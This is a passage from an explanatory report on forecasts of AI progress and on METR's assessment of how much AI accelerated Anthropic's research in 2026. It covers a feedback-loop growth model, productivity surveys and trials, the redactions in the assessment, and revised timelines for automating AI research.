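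| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January | Longest 50 per cent horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours |
| Cotra, revised | The same | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours |
| Cotra, January | Highest ECI, end of 2026 | 169 | 173.4 |
| Todd | Mythos, 50 per cent horizon | About 40 hours | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |
| Todd | Mythos, 80 per cent horizon | About 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |
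| Forecasting AI Futures | Mythos, 50 per cent horizon | 87 hours | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |
| Superforecasters | Longest 80 per cent horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May |

The forecasts that extended a trend over several years were mostly too low, while those that relied on one or two striking new models were mostly too high. A speed-up estimated from a single jump can depend heavily on where the faster trend is assumed to start. Forecasting AI Futures calculated that Mythos represents a 1.9-fold speed-up if the faster trend on Anthropic's index starts with Opus 4.5, but a 4.3-fold speed-up if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. It considered Mythos a likely outlier and noted that Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend.

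Forecasts of continually accelerating growth have done worse. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a curve on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. A commenter under tdo's post read the curve as forecasting an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6 reached only about 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026. Naam finds that the 80 per cent horizon for real work inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied.

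## Evidence from inside one AI company

Forecasts in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, such as the one in *AI 2027*, assume that AI will speed up AI research. Some economic models predict that automating this research would compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Benchmarks measure finished AI models, so they cannot show how much AI contributed to making them. In autumn 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out.

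### A model of the feedback loop

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much a fixed amount of computing power can achieve with it. Its growth rate g depends on how much research goes in and how hard further improvements are to find:

g = k · L^a · C^(1−a) / A^β

- L is research labour, from people and AI together.
- C is the computing power available for experiments.
- a is the weight of labour compared with computing. Tadepalli's model of Anthropic sets it at 0.55.
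- β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises.
- k is a constant.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as the company hires. Once AI does most of it, L grows with A, because better software provides more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose L doubles whenever A doubles, while C stays fixed. Each doubling of A then multiplies research effort by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Growth accelerates if β is less than a, meaning that each doubling of A makes further progress less than 1.46 times harder.

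The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and updates the growth rate after each doubling.

| Each doubling makes further progress | 2nd doubling | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times harder | 9.8 months | 8.1 | 6.6 | 5.4 | Faster than exponential |
| 1.46 times harder | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | Exponential |
| 2 times harder | 16.4 months | 22.4 | 30.6 | 41.8 | Slower than exponential |

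In the first row, any number of doublings would fit into five and a half years, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth. More computing power for experiments would speed up growth in every row. The formula may understate bottlenecks, because it assumes extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If an experiment needs a month on thousands of chips, a million more AI researchers would still have to wait for the result.

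AI can also speed up research without starting a feedback loop. If AI doubled every researcher's output and then stopped improving, g would rise once, by a factor of 1.46, and later fall as improvements got harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential only if g keeps rising.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR takes no payment for such work.

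METR's researchers saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, amounts of code and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive subjects. According to METR, as quoted by Zvi, two Anthropic researchers collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback throughout. Their help probably made the assessment better informed, but it also made METR more dependent on Anthropic, the company it was assessing.

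The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

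Epoch AI had already found that progress sped up in 2024 with reasoning models. METR's baseline mostly covers the period after that change, so the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one. If a fixed number of AECI points corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, as it roughly does for the public index, a rise 1.9 times as fast would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months, which would still be exponential growth.

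METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI but considers this share very uncertain. If the pace exactly doubled, an 80 per cent share means that without AI's help, Anthropic would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

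METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments. It found no evidence of one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

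The redactions cover the detailed description of METR's data and its analysis of bottlenecks, and limited how precisely METR could report its estimates of acceleration. Outsiders therefore cannot recalculate AI's 80 per cent share or judge whether a bottleneck is near. Seeing the evidence might not settle these questions either, because much of what was redacted allowed several plausible interpretations, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. METR's staff disagreed among themselves, although most of those on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled.

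Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. He promised to release Anthropic's own analysis in a report within weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement.

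Kaplan's December figures on training compute fit METR's finding but don't show how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Anthropic's August risk report had said that AI made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). METR's central estimates are compatible with that, since a pace of 2 with AI and 1.2 without it means AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

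Later assessments may be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, under terms announced in October, six METR employees work inside Anthropic and can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, though these include some details of how its models are built.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

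A single large jump could produce the same yearly average as a faster trend. If a company usually gains 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 9, it gains 19 points that year, or 1.9 times its usual rate, and returns to 10 the next year. Zvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could be read this way, with one jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

The evidence against a single jump comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. These models make a faster trend more likely, but they all finished training within about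 four months, a short period for estimating a trend.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that moves from behind the leaders to the front will improve faster than the record does, and Todd pointed out in the spring that Anthropic had previously lagged on the public index. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the record on that index rose by about 18.7 points a year, only 1.2 times the earlier rate of 15.5. METR's time horizons for public models also show no clear change of pace since 2024. Unreleased models could account for some of the difference between Anthropic's pace and that of the public record.

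METR thinks Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. It also thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. One such cause may be computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli credits for much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out.

The AECI also concentrates on tasks whose answers a program or language model can grade, so progress on less clearly defined work may have sped up less. But METR says its estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates appear to have risen further recently and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

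The assessment covers only one company. OpenAI gives automation only part of the credit for the faster fall in its own pretraining loss.

### Surveys and trials of productivity

Anthropic's staff report gains much larger than a doubling. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported half that figure with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the whole company.

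Earlier surveys at Anthropic found smaller productivity gains. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold, according to a forum post by wunan. A later survey found a fourfold gain for Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects to reading that figure literally and suggests that an outside group should question the staff. METR (2026) also criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report.

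People outside Anthropic report smaller gains from AI. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026, and they estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Value is a stricter measure than speed, because a researcher who uses AI to make ten extra charts that nobody needed has produced much more but added little value.

There is good experimental evidence that people misjudge these gains. METR (2025) ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes how 16 developers listed real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Most developers chose the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

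The developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, but their tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 on average, compared with about 80 by the developers' estimate, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The trial tested old models in one setting, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The developers' overestimate is more relevant, but dividing the 12-fold estimate by 1.5 would still leave an eightfold gain.

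METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested a speed-up of up to about 20 per cent. METR (2026) considers this a likely lower bound because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks. The trial also probably missed the most active users. As people become less willing to work without AI, randomised trials of this type will get harder to run, just when the gains may be largest.

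### From faster coding to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Coding is also only part of research. Suppose coding takes 40 hours of a 100-hour project and AI makes it eight times faster. The coding then takes 5 hours and the whole project takes 65, so the project goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 60 hours.

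Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reaches a higher figure because people can change how they work when code takes little effort to write. For example, a researcher can have AI build two ideas instead of spending days choosing between them. Kwa calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, eight times as much of it means each researcher's output more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

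One reply to Kwa argues that if research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work originally took half the time, the amount of code could at most double. An eightfold rise is therefore evidence that researchers can partly replace other work with code, unless much of the extra code has little value. Another reply describes how the extra code could have little value, using the example of a team that can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

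In a rough calculation, the gain shrinks at each later step. The first step assumes that coding was 40 per cent of research work and can partly replace the rest, so output rises by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. The second step uses Tadepalli's weight for labour, and the last uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms supplied about 54 per cent of past capability gains and training compute supplied the remainder.

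| Step | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | Measured | 8 |
| Output per researcher | 8^0.4 | 2.3 |
| Algorithmic progress, with the same computing for experiments | 2.3^0.55 | 1.6 |
| Growth in capability, with training compute growing as before | 0.46 + 0.54 × 1.6 | 1.3 |

An eightfold gain in code therefore makes capability grow 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range. If researchers really were 12 times as productive, the last two steps of the calculation would make it grow about 2.6 times as fast. Researchers would have to be nearly seven times as productive for AI alone to double the pace. The 12-fold reports and METR's doubling are less contradictory than they look, but the doubling requires much larger productivity gains than the controlled trials have found. More computing power for experiments, or help from AI with work other than coding, could account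 for part of the difference.

Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. If people continue to choose the goals while AI speeds up everything else, choosing them will take up a growing share of research time and limit further acceleration.

### Revised forecasts

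The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had already moved its forecasts to later dates before METR's assessment. Its December 2025 model put the typical date for an AI that automates nearly all software development at May 2031, and for superintelligence at July 2034. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 一色 attributes the delay to practical limits that the new model included, such as shortages of electricity and chips and slow data-centre construction.

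On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. The authors now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW.

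METR's result surprised many people who follow the subject closely, including METR's own team. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi also quotes an extrapolation by Todd from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly fully automates it by the end of that year.

These forecasts do not independently confirm acceleration, because the AI Futures Project's main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. An error in that estimate would also affect the project's forecast dates. A doubled pace does not show how much harder the next improvements will be, so it is compatible with all three rows of the feedback model. Full automation by 2027 would require AI to learn to choose research goals well, which the AECI hardly tests because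 its tasks are well specified.
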